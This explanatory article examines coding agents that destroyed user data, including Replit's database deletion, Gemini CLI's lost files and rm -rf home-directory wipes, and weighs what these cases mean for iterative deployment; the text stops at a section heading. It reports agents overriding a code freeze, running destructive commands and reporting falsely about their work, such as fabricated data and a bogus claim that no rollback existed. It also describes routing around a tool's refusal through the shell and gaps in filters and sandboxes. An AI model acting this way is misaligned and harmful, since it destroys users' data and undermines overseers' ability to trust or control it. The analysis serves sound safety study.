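# Coding agents that delete data, and whether learning from release still works when errors are hard to undo

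## Coding agents, their permissions and the idea of learning from release

A coding agent is a language model that writes software using tools to read and change files, run commands and call online services. Two of the best known are Claude Code, from the AI company Anthropic, and Codex, from OpenAI. Both came out in the first half of 2025 as programs that run in a terminal on the developer's computer. Developers use them for tasks such as fixing a failing test, renaming a few hundred files or building a small application, and often let them run unsupervised.

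The access that makes this possible also lets an agent destroy data. In July 2025 an agent on the programming service Replit deleted a customer's production database, the live data that a working service depends on. Since then coding agents have erased home directories and whole drives, and some owners never got their files back. These losses bear on iterative deployment, an approach to AI safety that OpenAI in particular has long defended. It means releasing systems in steps, observing how they fail in use, and correcting them before the next step. OpenAI developed the approach when a typical failure was a bad piece of text, and people disagree about whether it still works when an agent can delete a database.

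### One request through the agent loop

A language model on its own produces only text. To do something, such as edit a file or run a command, it makes a request called a tool call. A second program, the harness, carries out the tool calls and determines which ones need permission. Bolin (2026) traced one small job through OpenAI's harness in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*.

The user types a request to add an architecture diagram to the README, the file that introduces a software project. The harness adds this request to the end of a much longer text, which contains general instructions, a list of the tools the model may call, a description of which folders commands may write to and when to ask the user, any standing instructions the user has saved, and the name of the current folder. It then sends the full text to the model. In Bolin's example, the model answers with a little reasoning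 and a tool call to run `cat README.md`, a command that prints the file. The harness runs the command on the user's machine, adds the output to the end of the text and sends it all back to the model, which can now read the README and request an edit.

This loop repeats until the model replies without a tool call, for example to say it has added a diagram of the client and the server. Control then returns to the user. If the user asks for a change to the diagram, the loop starts again with the full history attached.

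A single request can involve hundreds of tool calls, and as Bolin points out, the agent's main output is often the changes it makes on the machine rather than its final message. That message describes work already done, and nothing in the loop guarantees that it is accurate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of public reports of agents misusing files, describes an agent that reported "No problems occurred" just after it had erased a file.

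A model can take in only so much text at once, so when the history of a long job grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. The shorter version may omit an instruction the user gave early on, such as to leave a certain folder alone. Zhong and colleagues found cases of this, and they note that a better model alone would not help, since the model no longer receives the instruction.

Most of an agent's power comes from the shell, the program that runs typed commands. The other built-in tools do fixed things like reading a file, replacing a passage or searching a folder, but the shell tool accepts any command. An operating system allows or blocks a file deletion largely based on which user account the program requesting it runs under. The harness starts the shell under the developer's account, so the operating system treats a deletion the model requested the same way as one the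 developer typed.

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* calls this inheritance of permissions "implicit and total". The description is accurate, though Docker sells software for isolating programs and has an interest in saying so. Anthropic's *Claude Code*, a guide from April 2025, presented it as a convenience that the agent inherits the user's shell environment, including all of the user's tools. If the developer has logged in to a cloud provider from that terminal, or keeps a database password in the project folder, the agent's commands can use them too. The shell also carries out short commands exactly as written. The character `~` stands for the user's home directory, so a deletion command that points at `~` by mistake will remove everything the user keeps there, and the standard command for deleting files does not move them to a trash folder first.

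### The guards that existed by mid-2025

Harness developers knew all this and built protections. The simplest are rules on the built-in tools. The harness contains the code that edits files, so it can check a file's location before each edit and allow the edit, refuse it or ask the user. These checks are precise, but they cover only the built-in tools. Zhong and colleagues report that when the built-in reading tool refused to open a file, agents printed it with `cat` through the shell.

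Shell commands therefore need their own safeguard. In 2025 this was usually the approval prompt, which the harness shows the user before it runs a tool call. According to Anthropic's *Manage permissions and security* (2025), Claude Code read, listed and searched files without asking, but asked before it edited a file or ran a shell command. The user could approve the action and tell Claude Code not to ask again. This approval lasted until the end of the session for file edits, and permanently for the same shell command in the same project folder.

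Filters reduce the number of questions an agent asks the user. A filter compares the text of a command with a list of patterns that allow the command, block it or send it to the user. In May 2025, Claude Code blocked `curl` and `wget`, which fetch material from the web. By 2026 the lists had grown long. Zhong and colleagues counted about 150 default rules in Claude Code and 120 in Codex, where the rules took up 4,700 lines of code. Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, shipped with no default rules.

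A filter checks the wording of a command, but the user cares about its effect. Someone who wants to prevent deletion has to block `rm`, `unlink`, `find` with its delete option, Python code that calls `os.remove`, and an open-ended list of other commands. A harmless-looking command can also do almost anything. For example, `python3 setup.py` is a routine way to install a package, and it runs whatever code `setup.py` contains. A user who reads the approval prompt has the same problem as the filter, because the prompt shows the command and not its effect on the files.

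A sandbox avoids this problem. It is a restriction enforced by the operating system on which files and networks a command can reach, however the command is worded. According to OpenAI's README for an early version of Codex, the agent's commands on Apple computers could read every file but change only those in the project folder, temporary folders and Codex's own settings folder, and they could not use the network. According to *Sandbox*, a later OpenAI documentation page, any program that such a command starts has the same limits. On Linux, the early version had no sandbox by default, and OpenAI recommended running Codex inside a Docker container, a sealed-off environment with its own view of the files.

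Sandboxes also have gaps. A command inside one can still delete anything in the project folder, since the agent needs to write there to do its job. Sandboxes can also block legitimate work, because test suites and builds often need files or network access that the sandbox forbids. Several harnesses respond to such a failure by offering to rerun the command without the sandbox. Bolin notes that Codex's sandbox covers only Codex's own shell tool. Developers can connect other tools through a standard called MCP, such as one that talks to a database on another company's servers, and those tools have to supply their own protection. Restrictions on local files don't protect a remote database from commands sent through such a tool.

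### Full-access mode

Each of these products also had a way to turn the guards off. In full-access mode, which goes by different names in different products, the agent runs commands without approval prompts or a sandbox. In Codex, this mode combines two separate settings, one that removes the limits on files and network access and one that turns off approval prompts. A user can turn off only the prompts, and the agent then works unattended inside a sandbox. Documentation from later in 2025 gave the combination the short name `--yolo` and marked it as not recommended (OpenAI, 2025). Claude Code's version is the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions`. Anthropic warned that it could lead to data loss, system corruption or data theft, and advised people to use it only in a container without internet access.

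The table sets these 2025 settings side by side.

| Setting | Edits files without asking | Runs shell commands without asking | What still limits a command |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, default | No | No | The user's answer and a short blocklist |
| Codex, Suggest (default) | No | No | The user's answer |
| Codex, Auto Edit | Yes | No | The user's answer |
| Codex, Full Auto | Yes | Yes | On Apple computers, a sandbox around the project folder with the network off |
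| Codex, full access | Yes | Yes | Nothing in the harness |
| Claude Code, permissions skipped | Yes | Yes | Nothing, unless the user supplies a container |

In full-access mode, the only remaining safeguards are the model's own training and the operating system's restrictions on the user, which are few on a developer's laptop.

People had an obvious reason to choose the setting anyway. An agent that stops to ask hundreds of questions in a session needs someone sitting beside it, but agents were meant to work unattended. OpenAI's help page recommended Full Auto, the sandboxed mode, for longer tasks "while you grab a coffee". Anthropic's guide suggested skipping permissions for chores such as fixing style errors, under the heading "Safe YOLO mode", alongside the advice about containers. Zhong and colleagues describe how users who keep the prompts on tire of them and start to approve everything.

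Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI anticipated this when GPT-4 was still the current model. In their white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, they recommended that agents get a person's approval for decisions too important to get wrong, such as a large irreversible payment. They also warned that users who must approve many decisions have to approve each one too quickly to think about it properly. Their list of open questions included how to keep such approvals from becoming a "rubber stamp".

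### Degrees of reversibility

How much a bad command matters depends largely on whether anyone can undo it. A destructive action is a tool call that deletes or overwrites data, even if someone can restore it. Clearing a folder of temporary files, for example, is destructive but does no harm. An irreversible action is one whose effect nobody can undo, and it may be harmless or exactly what the user asked for, like sending an email. An unrecoverable loss is harm from a destructive action that no backup, repair or rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) can reverse.

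The mildest case is a bad edit to a file under version control. Most programmers use Git, which stores a history of saved versions called commits. If an agent ruins a source file, `git checkout` restores the last committed version in about a second. Much of the early advice about coding agents relies on being able to restore files this way. A university guide, Gnosis Research Center's *Claude Code*, calls version control the user's safety net and tells readers to commit early and often. Codex showed a warning when someone started Auto Edit or Full Auto in a folder that Git did not track. Anthropic suggested that users could let the agent take actions that were "easy to undo", such as file edits and Git commits, without asking first.

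Git protects less than this advice might suggest to a newcomer. Zhong and colleagues point out that it tracks only selected files inside one project. Developers deliberately exclude some files, often those that are very large or contain passwords, and Git has no saved version of anything written since the last commit. It keeps the history in an ordinary folder named `.git`, which an agent can delete along with everything else.

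A deletion that can be undone only from a backup is worse than one Git can undo, but still bearable. Suppose an agent removes a folder of documents that was never in Git, and another machine has a copy from the previous night. The owner can restore the documents with some work, but loses any changes made since the copy. Zhong and colleagues put recovery from backups among the cases that take substantial effort, and recovery through Git among the easy ones.

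If the agent deletes the only copy of the data, there is nothing to restore it from. The command and the model's mistake can be the same as in the previous case, with the only difference being whether another copy existed. Neither the command nor the approval prompt shows this, so judging how bad the error was requires knowing what the user had backed up. Users often don't know this themselves until they check.

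An agent can also cause harm without deleting anything, by leaking a password. It might read a file with a password in it and send the contents somewhere it should not, perhaps because an attacker planted instructions on a web page that the agent was reading. Changing the password stops further use of the old one, but doesn't retrieve what somebody already copied with it. Zhong and colleagues write that a leaked credential "cannot be unread". They conclude that changes to files can go ahead as long as the system can reverse them later, but access to secrets must be checked beforehand.

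Shavit and colleagues had earlier stated the principle that actions people review only afterward should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval first. The default settings of 2025 loosely followed it by letting the agent read freely and requiring approval for most other actions. Full-access mode does not follow it, because a command that lists the files in a folder and a command that erases the folder both run immediately, without anyone seeing them first.

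### The case for learning from release

OpenAI's early approach was closer to the opposite of iterative deployment. In 2019 it withheld its language model GPT-2 because of concerns about malicious use, then released a partial version, and months later the full one. In June 2020 it began giving developers access to GPT-3 through an online interface, at first in a private trial, and its staff watched how people used it.

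OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is the fullest early account of learning from release. It describes how the company routinely assessed risks before a release, started with a small group of users, piloted new uses with a few customers, monitored usage, capped how much anyone could generate, and reviewed incidents. Its central claim is that deployment had taught OpenAI far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have.

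The evidence for this was fairly good. OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, which are organized campaigns of misleading political content. It stopped hundreds of people trying to misuse GPT-3, but their purposes were much more varied and included spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. Existing academic tests did not reflect the problems OpenAI's staff met in practice, so the staff built new ones.

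The best single example is in a footnote. OpenAI capped the length of the text its model would generate because earlier influence campaigns had relied on long misleading articles. It then ran a pilot with longer outputs and found that the cap had little effect on violations of its policies. The staff came to think that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater danger. OpenAI's original guess was reasonable, and the pilot showed that it was wrong without doing great harm.

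OpenAI was reporting on its own conduct while selling access to the models, but it admitted mistakes. It said that it had not filtered toxic material out of GPT-3's training data as aggressively as it might have, because it had thought of the model as an internal research project, and that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse. It also said that the lessons applied mostly to companies that offer models through an online interface, and it did not suggest that the same approach suited all possible AI systems.

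OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) extends the argument to artificial general intelligence, which it defines as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argues that most expert predictions about AI have been wrong so far, which makes planning "in a vacuum" very difficult. It therefore favors releasing less powerful versions first and learning from them, to minimize situations in which humanity gets only one chance. A gradual transition would also give people and institutions time to adapt and to work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI adds that if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted, it would significantly change its plans for continuous release.

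OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from early 2025, made the practice a principle and explained the reasoning behind it. It argued that if AI were to leap suddenly from toy problems to changing the world, developers could prepare only by treating today's weak systems with exaggerated caution. OpenAI said it had once held this view and had withheld GPT-2 because of it. It now expected steady progress through a series of increasingly useful systems, which would let developers make each new system safe by studying how the previous one behaves in use. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and the first-named author of the 2022 text, accused the company of rewriting its history with this account of GPT-2.

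In the 2025 text, OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and foresees cases in which it would release a system only to trusted users or into a restricted environment. The text also briefly mentions the kind of failure at issue here when it gives, as an example of misaligned AI, a system that takes actions on a user's behalf with unintended negative consequences.

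The three texts argue roughly that nobody can work out from theory alone how an AI system will fail, and that real use reveals the failures. On this view, systems improve gradually and what developers learn from one helps them with the next, so they should release early, when mistakes do little damage. The argument was strong for chatbots and text generators. But it assumes that each error is small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from, which the texts mostly leave unstated. An error that ruins someone may still teach the developer something, but the person it ruined doesn't benefit from the lesson, and developers learn nothing from an error that nobody notices.

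Both conditions were easy to meet with text. OpenAI ran GPT-3 on its own servers, where it could review what customers were doing and cut off those who broke its rules. A coding agent still sends its text to the company's servers, but its commands take effect on the user's machine. The company has no direct way to know whether a deleted folder was the only copy. OpenAI has also agreed not to keep some customers' data, so its staff cannot review that data later.

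An agent's errors can also be larger than a chatbot's. A chatbot's wrong answer can do harm, but a person has to believe it and act on it first, and can instead ignore it or look the matter up. Anthropic's *Best practices*, its later guide to Claude Code, contrasts a chatbot that "answers questions and waits" with an agent that can run commands and make changes while the user watches or walks away. A command has already run by the time the user reads about it. Shavit and colleagues imagined a user outside Japan who asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

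OpenAI had measured something like this before the losses of July 2025. In January of that year it released Operator, an agent that uses a web browser on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) lists "model mistakes" as a separate risk area, alongside harmful tasks and attacks by third parties. In May, in the system card for a newer version, OpenAI defined the category as actions "misaligned with the user's intent, potentially causing harm". Sherwood News reported that Operator had made mistakes on 13 of 100 sample tasks in OpenAI's testing, including emailing the wrong person and setting the wrong date for a reminder to take medication. Some were nuisances that a user could easily reverse. The newsletter thezvi put the rate of serious errors at 5 percent.

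One hundred tasks is a small sample, and booking tables differs from managing a database. Still, OpenAI found the errors before release, and in its tests, having Operator ask the user to confirm important steps cut the error rate by about 90 percent. Full-access mode in a coding agent turns off this kind of confirmation.

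## The July 2025 losses at Replit and in Gemini CLI

Two coding agents destroyed users' data within days of each other in July 2025, and both users published accounts. On July 18, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, reported that Replit's agent had deleted his production database. On July 21, Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, lost a folder of files to Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal. Lemkin got his data back, but Gupta apparently did not recover his files.

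### Nine days on Replit

Lemkin founded SaaStr, an online community and events business for people who start software companies. On Replit, a customer describes an application in plain language, the agent writes it, and the customer presses a button to put it online. People call this vibe coding, and Replit advertised itself as the safest place for it. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025) recounts Lemkin's trial of Replit through his posts.

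On July 12 he wrote that he had built a prototype in a few hours. By July 17, which he counted as day seven, he had run up $607.70 in charges on top of his $25 monthly plan, and he called Replit the most addictive app he had used since childhood. The next day he complained angrily that the agent had spent the whole day covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and that it had misreported a unit test, a small automatic check that a piece of code works. In a video he said he had also found a database of 4,000 people who did not exist.

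Then Lemkin discovered that the agent had deleted the live database, even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. Tom's Hardware places the discovery on day nine of his count, which doesn't quite match the July 18 date on his post about it. He asked the agent whether it had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze, and it answered yes, with a bulleted list of what it had done. The deleted records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

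The Replit loss was probably smaller than headlines about a company's entire database suggest. SaaStr says it was still building the app for its community, after more than 100 hours of work with the agent.

Many retellings also conflate the invented data with the deletion. SFist (2025), for example, reported that the agent fabricated reports and user data to cover up the deletion. In The Register's account, the fake data came before the deletion, and Lemkin complained that it hid bugs. The agent's false statement after the deletion was about recovery. It told Lemkin that Replit's rollback did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every version of his. On July 19 he reported that the rollback had worked.

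The rollback feature already existed and was publicly documented. In its changelog for May 16, Replit (2025) had announced previews of an app's earlier checkpoints and a "time travel" tool, and The Stack found a passage in Replit's quick-start guide stating that a rollback also reverses database changes. According to SaaStr, the agent gave its false answer because it had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, and that answer nearly prevented the recovery. Even after the recovery, Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* reported that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Fast Company correctly reported that the data was recovered in its interview with Replit's chief executive, part of which is reproduced in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a Spanish university's blog. Fast Company credited Replit with the recovery, though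 from Lemkin's posts it seems he needed only the ordinary rollback.

Lemkin went back to work on the app on July 19. On July 20 he tried to impose another freeze, and wrote that apps like Replit had no way to enforce one. He added that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after he posted this. He also found that Replit could not guarantee that it would run a unit test without deleting a database, and concluded that the service was not ready for its intended users, who want to sell software without knowing how to program.

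### Why the freeze had no effect

Software companies usually enforce a code freeze by blocking new versions in the publishing system or by withdrawing people's right to make changes. Lemkin's freeze consisted only of written instructions. He typed some into the conversation, eleven times in capital letters by his count. Another, in a file of standing instructions called `replit.md`, read "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission".

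Such a file only adds text to the model's input, which makes some replies less likely. Replit's harness did not check the agent's commands against the freeze, and the agent kept its access to the database throughout, so the database ran the model's destructive command like any other.

According to Hackaday, the command was a database push. In common tools, a push changes a database's structure to match a description in the code, and where the two differ it can delete whole tables and their records. Developers run it routinely while designing an app. It is hard to filter because the same push that is harmless on an empty test database can destroy the data in a full one.

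Lemkin's agent quoted his instruction back to him afterward, so it still had access to the text. That makes forgetting a poor explanation for what happened, although agents can lose an early instruction when the harness shortens a long history, as Zhong and colleagues documented. SaaStr lists the lack of a planning-only mode among the causes. Without one, Lemkin couldn't safely discuss the problem with the agent, because every question went to an agent that could also edit the app.

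The freeze would have mattered much less if the agent had been working on a copy of the database. Professional teams normally keep a development database of disposable test records separate from the production database. On Replit, each app had one database for both purposes. Lemkin hadn't known this, and SaaStr partly accepts the blame, writing that it never imagined the two would be the same.

Replit probably used a single database for simplicity. It was selling people with no coding experience a quick way to turn an idea into a working website. With two databases, they would have had to know which one they were looking at and how changes got from one to the other. But with only one, every experiment ran on the customer's real data.

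### What Replit changed

SaaStr reports that Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, announced a list of changes within 72 hours. The most important was separating the two databases, which Tessl reports happened on the Monday. PulseAugur's *Replit enhances AI coding with safer deployments and enterprise data integrations* quotes the opening lines of Replit's announcement, in which the company conceded that a single database had made it hard to test and release updates safely. According to Plushcap's *Introducing a safer way to Vibe Code with Replit Databases*, new apps got the change first, as a beta. Replit told SaaStr that it would move existing apps over automatically.

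The agent now works on the development database by default. This would have prevented Lemkin's loss no matter what the model did or was instructed to do, because the push would have gone to the development copy.

According to its current documentation, Replit also lets the agent see production data only through a read replica, a second copy that follows the live database but accepts no changes. In February 2026, Replit gave the agent access to the logs of live apps so that it could find and fix errors that real users run into (Replit, 2026). The agent can therefore see production again but cannot write to it.

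The replica does not stop an agent from leaking customer records that it can read. It is also a feature of databases that Replit manages, and a project can use a different database. Replit's instructions for identifying the production database include checking the project's stored passwords and keys for other database connections. If the agent can run code that uses such a connection, the replica does not protect that database.

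Masad's list also included easier recovery. Briefly's *Replit makes vibe-y promise to prevent vibe coding disasters* mentions one-click restore for whole projects. Plushcap's *Doubling down on our commitment to secure vibe coding* describes automatic checkpoints of a project's entire state, which according to SaaStr includes the code, the conversation with the agent and the database contents. Restoring a project limits the damage from a deletion to whatever changed after the last checkpoint, provided that the user knows the feature exists. Replit therefore also gave the agent access to its documentation, which addresses the error that came closest to making Lemkin's loss permanent.

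Replit took longer to release a planning mode. Masad wrote that the company had heard the "code freeze" complaint and was working on a mode for chatting and planning only. AlternativeTo's *Replit launches Plan Mode for AI-assisted planning without code changes* dates the launch to September 2025. On October 1, Sawers (2025) reported in *Replit puts AI coding agents on a leash with plan mode* that users could discuss designs and draw up task lists with the agent without changing code or data. Tessl notes that Anthropic had added a similar mode to Claude Code shortly before Lemkin's loss.

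Plan Mode would have let Lemkin ask questions during his freeze without risk. SaaStr doubted that Plan Mode was a true freeze, and that seems right, because a user who wants one bug fixed and everything else left alone has to switch back to the normal mode, where the agent can edit the whole app.

It is also unclear how reliably Plan Mode prevents code changes. In a thread on Replit's user forum, *New agent Build & Plan modes*, one customer warned that this was not fully guaranteed, but the customer's source was the agent itself, which had been wrong about rollback in July. Replit's documentation is a better reason for doubt. One page, *Plan Mode*, presents planning as a distinct mode. On another page, Replit tells users that they don't need a separate mode, that they can ask for a plan, and that they should state explicitly if they don't want it carried out. If the second page describes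 the current product, someone who wants only a plan is again relying on the agent to follow an instruction.

This is a favorable case for iterative deployment. A customer ran into a failure and published it, and within days the company had begun to remove the cause for everyone. But the case is less impressive because keeping test data apart from live data was standard practice long before coding agents existed, so Replit's staff did not need a deleted database to learn to do it. And the failure did little lasting harm only because Replit had already built a rollback that covered databases.

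### The folder that did not exist

Gupta, who works at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was using Gemini CLI on his own Windows computer. He described himself as a curious product manager and not a developer, according to *Google Gemini deletes user’s code* (2025), a copy of a report by the news site Mashable. The files were in a test folder he had made for experiments with Claude Code. He asked Gemini CLI to rename that folder and move its contents into a new one called `anuraag_xyz project`.

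The agent's first reply was sensible. According to the AI Incident Database, it recognized that it could not rename the folder it was running in and proposed creating the new folder, then moving the files. It issued a `mkdir` command, which creates a folder, with a path that began with `..\`. This prefix refers to the folder one level up, so the new folder would have been beside the old one. Gupta says the command failed and the agent continued as though it had succeeded.

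Gemini CLI then ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, in which the asterisk stands for every file in the current folder. The `move` command puts a file into the destination folder if that folder exists. If nothing with that name exists, it renames the file to that name. Gupta concluded that Windows had renamed his files one at a time to the name meant for the folder, so that each overwrote the one before, which would leave a single file. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* repeats this explanation.

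The agent then looked for the files but could not find them. Its apology, which included the line "I have failed you completely and catastrophically", made the case famous.

Gupta's explanation that the files were overwritten is less certain than most retellings suggest. He wrote that he knew almost nothing about the Windows command line and had used AI to help with the analysis, and he asked experts to correct it. Programmers on the forum Hacker News challenged it in a thread reproduced on the site frontpage. One wrote that Windows refuses to move several files onto a single name and stops with an error. Others followed Gupta's link to Microsoft's documentation and did not find the behavior he described. Another pointed out that if he were right, one file named `anuraag_xyz project` should have been left in the parent folder, but the listing in his transcript shows no such file. The commenters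 did not agree on another explanation, though some suspected that Gemini CLI's restrictions on paths outside the project had interfered with the commands.

Even the failure of `mkdir` is partly a guess. The agent wrote in its apology that the command had "likely" failed, and the main evidence is that the folder was missing afterward.

Whatever the exact mechanism, the agent moved a person's files to a destination without confirming that it existed. It could easily have checked, because every command returns a number when it finishes, with zero meaning success, and one more command would have listed the contents of the parent folder. The files went missing at the second command, so pausing to check after the first would have saved them.

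The agent wrote that security constraints prevented it from looking outside the project folder, even though it had just issued shell commands that pointed there. If the constraint was real, it covered the agent's file-reading tools but not its shell, so the agent could send files out of the project but could not look for them afterward.

Some commenters asked why Gupta had not turned on Gemini CLI's sandbox. Another replied that the sandbox wouldn't have helped, because the files disappeared from inside the project folder. That commenter thought the product needed a reliable way to undo any sequence of changes, and a loud warning before any command it could not undo.

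Gupta ended his post by writing that he was ready to pay for Claude, an AI that would not accidentally delete his files. Many people replied that Claude had deleted theirs. One had watched it delete every file in a folder of database code to redo a task already marked as done. He lost nothing because he saved a version in Git before each request. Another said Claude deleted a program's main file, detected the deletion, and restored the file with an undo command, which worked because the user had told it to save a version after every command it ran. These anonymous anecdotes can't show how common such errors were, but they don't support the idea that the problem was unique to Google's product.

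Google's reaction is hard to trace. It did not respond to Mashable's request for comment, according to Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files*. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, mentions urgent patches. But the entry is an AI-generated summary that merges Gupta's loss with a separate security flaw that could have let attackers steal data, so it is not good evidence that Google fixed the problem that caused Gupta to lose his files.

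### Which loss was permanent

Both agents reported that the data was permanently lost, but Lemkin's was recoverable, so Gemini's description of an irreversible failure does not prove that Gupta's files were lost for good. Better evidence is that attempts to reverse the moves failed, according to the AI Incident Database, and that only the last file survived, according to Slashdot's extract from Mashable. This evidence rests on Gupta's own account, and he was not an expert, but as far as he could establish, the loss was unrecoverable.

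Gupta's loss was also minor, since the missing code was experimental and he had kept his tests in a separate folder. The deletion in Lemkin's case looked far worse, but the data was restored. The two agents made comparable mistakes, and the outcomes differed because Replit's servers had been saving checkpoints automatically, while Gupta's folder had no comparable protection.

The difference also affects how much a company can repair. Replit runs the databases on its own servers, so its engineers could separate development databases from production ones for every customer. Gemini CLI runs on computers that Google does not manage. Google can change how the program checks its commands, but it can't control whether a user's folder is backed up.

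### What an agent's confession is worth

Much of the coverage focused on what the two agents wrote afterward. Replit's agent wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error of judgement" and violated Lemkin's trust, and it rated the severity of its actions on a 100-point scale when he asked it to. Fortune and others repeated its statement that it had panicked, and SaaStr connects that statement to database queries that came back empty. Gemini's apology included the phrase "gross incompetence".

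The agents produced these accounts of their behavior the way models answer any question, by generating a plausible continuation of the session's text. That text includes the commands and their output, so an account of which command ran can draw on a record and may well be right. The text contains no record of a motive, beyond any reasoning the model wrote down at the time.

One commenter in frontpage's copy of the Hacker News thread described a test in which the user writes a fake history of the model doing something absurd, then asks the model why it did it. According to the commenter, the model will give a reason, such as that it was testing whether the user was paying attention. If a model explains actions it never took as readily as real ones, its explanation of a real action is poor evidence of why it took that action.

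Another commenter defended asking the model what went wrong anyway. The history of a session can be very long, and a model can read it and suggest where things went wrong much faster than a person can. Some tools don't show users the full history, so the model has information they lack. The commenter argued only for treating the answer as a lead to check, and these reasons support that.

The wording of Lemkin's question also matters. He had already stated in it that the agent deleted the database without permission during a freeze, and the agent agreed and elaborated. A model trained to be helpful and agreeable will tend to accept such a framing, and is likely to give an upset user a contrite answer. People often say that a junior employee "panicked" just before a disaster, so it is a natural word for a model to use here. Its use doesn't show that anything like panic took place.

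For the same reason, the agent's false statement about rollback is weak evidence of a lie. SaaStr mostly puts the word in quotation marks. A lie requires the speaker to know the statement is false, and an agent without access to the documentation may have generated a plausible but wrong answer. The fabricated data and the misreported unit test are more troubling, and the evidence there doesn't depend on the agent's confessions, because Lemkin found the invented records himself. Whatever the cause, they show that the agent's reports on its own work were unreliable, a pattern that researchers later measured across many incidents.

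Even the figures for the size of the loss, 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, came from the agent, according to Tom's Hardware. They are credible mainly because SaaStr, which owned the data and got it back, repeats them. Gemini's guess about the failed `mkdir` became the standard account of what happened to Gupta's files without any such confirmation.

Trusting an agent is riskiest just after a deletion, when the owner is deciding whether to keep looking for the data. Lemkin's agent told him there was nothing left to restore, and if he had believed it, he would have permanently lost data that could be recovered. SaaStr now advises companies to test their backups and recovery procedures without relying on the AI for information about them.

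## Wiped home directories, drives and a cloud service, October 2025 to February 2026

In both July losses, the agent destroyed the data it was working on: the database behind Lemkin's app and the folder Gupta wanted to move. Reports from October 2025 onward described wider damage, with agents doing a small cleanup inside one project deleting the owner's home directory or a whole drive, most of it unrelated to the task.

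### Home directories and the tilde

On Macs and Linux machines, the command `rm` deletes files. With the option `-r` it also deletes folders and everything inside them, and with `-f` it deletes without confirmation. Before `rm` starts, the shell splits the command at the spaces and replaces a tilde at the start of a word with the path of the user's home directory, so `rm` receives only the resulting paths.

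On December 8, 2025, a Reddit user called LovesWorkin reported that Claude Code had run this command while cleaning up an old project:

`rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`

The first three items are project folders that a cleanup might well remove. The shell expanded the fourth to something like `/Users/name/`, and `rm` deleted it along with the others.

Docker's *AI Coding Agent Horror Stories* reports that the user lost the Desktop, Documents and Downloads folders, the settings of every app, and the Keychain, where macOS stores passwords and logins. Without the Keychain, Claude Code could no longer log in to Anthropic's servers. Docker reports that the user recovered none of the files. Solid-state drives routinely erase space that the operating system has marked as free, and this drive had already done so when the user attempted the recovery.

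Nobody knows why the model added the fourth item. Docker guesses that the model may have taken "clean up" to include the home directory, or imitated shell snippets from its training data. There is better evidence for the command itself. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, reproduced the diagnosis, which Claude wrote after reading the user's log.

In a Hacker News thread copied on frontpage, one commenter saw little evidence that the incident had happened. Another found a remark by the poster about never having had trouble with "yolo mode" before. If the post is genuine, the approval prompts were off, and Claude Code ran a command that it would normally have shown the user first.

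Cursor's agent has reportedly made the same error as Claude Code. In an undated post on Cursor's forum, *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command (‘rm -rf ~’) During Development Session*, a user says they asked for help with a web demo and the agent ran `rm -rf ~ && ls -la`, which deletes the home directory and then lists what is left. macOS protections blocked some of the deletions, so the user lost only part of the data.

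A report from November 28, 2025, issue 12637 in Claude Code's GitHub bug tracker, describes the same result from a more unusual cause. According to Docker, Claude Code had earlier created a folder named `~`, which is possible because most programs treat the tilde as an ordinary character and only the shell gives it a special meaning. The agent later noticed the stray folder and tried to remove it with `rm -rf ~`, but the shell replaced the tilde with the path of the real home directory before running `rm`. Quoting the tilde or writing `./~` would have made the command target the stray folder.

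Here the agent had the right aim, and its command would look right to anyone who had just seen a folder named `~` in a listing. An approval prompt would have helped only a user who remembered that the shell expands `~` to the home directory.

Mike Wolak's case, from October 21, is the most troubling of the three because Wolak had not turned off the guards. Wolak was running Claude Code on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, inside Windows. In issue 10077, Wolak reported that the agent had started deleting from the root, the folder that contains every other folder on the system. The logs contained thousands of "Permission denied" messages for the operating system folders `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`. The ordinary limits on Wolak's account protected those folders, but every file Wolak owned was gone.

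Docker says Claude Code's permission system failed to detect how the command would expand before Wolak approved it. That may be right, but it is hard to confirm because, according to Adversa AI's *Nine AI coding agent incidents that ended with deleted data*, the log recorded the command's output but not the command. The error messages show roughly where the deletion began, but not what text Wolak saw in the approval prompt. Docker and Adversa AI both sell protection against such accidents. Anthropic labeled the issue a bug and a security matter. Adversa AI says Wolak recovered nothing.

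One commenter in frontpage's thread had seen a related gap, also with the prompts on. Claude Code was supposed to stay inside one folder, but it opened a file outside it using a path that began with that folder's name and then used a series of `..` steps to leave it. Here too, the path looked more limited than it was.

The same thread helps explain why people turned the prompts off despite such risks. One developer complained of having to approve something every 3 to 15 seconds, and would have accepted an interruption every 5 to 15 minutes. Another approved every command and still found the agent much faster than working alone. A third suggested giving the agent its own user account without administrator rights, so that a stray tilde would point to the agent's home directory instead of the developer's. This takes little effort and prevents the worst outcome, although the agent can still read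 any file that is open to all users.

### A cache on drive D

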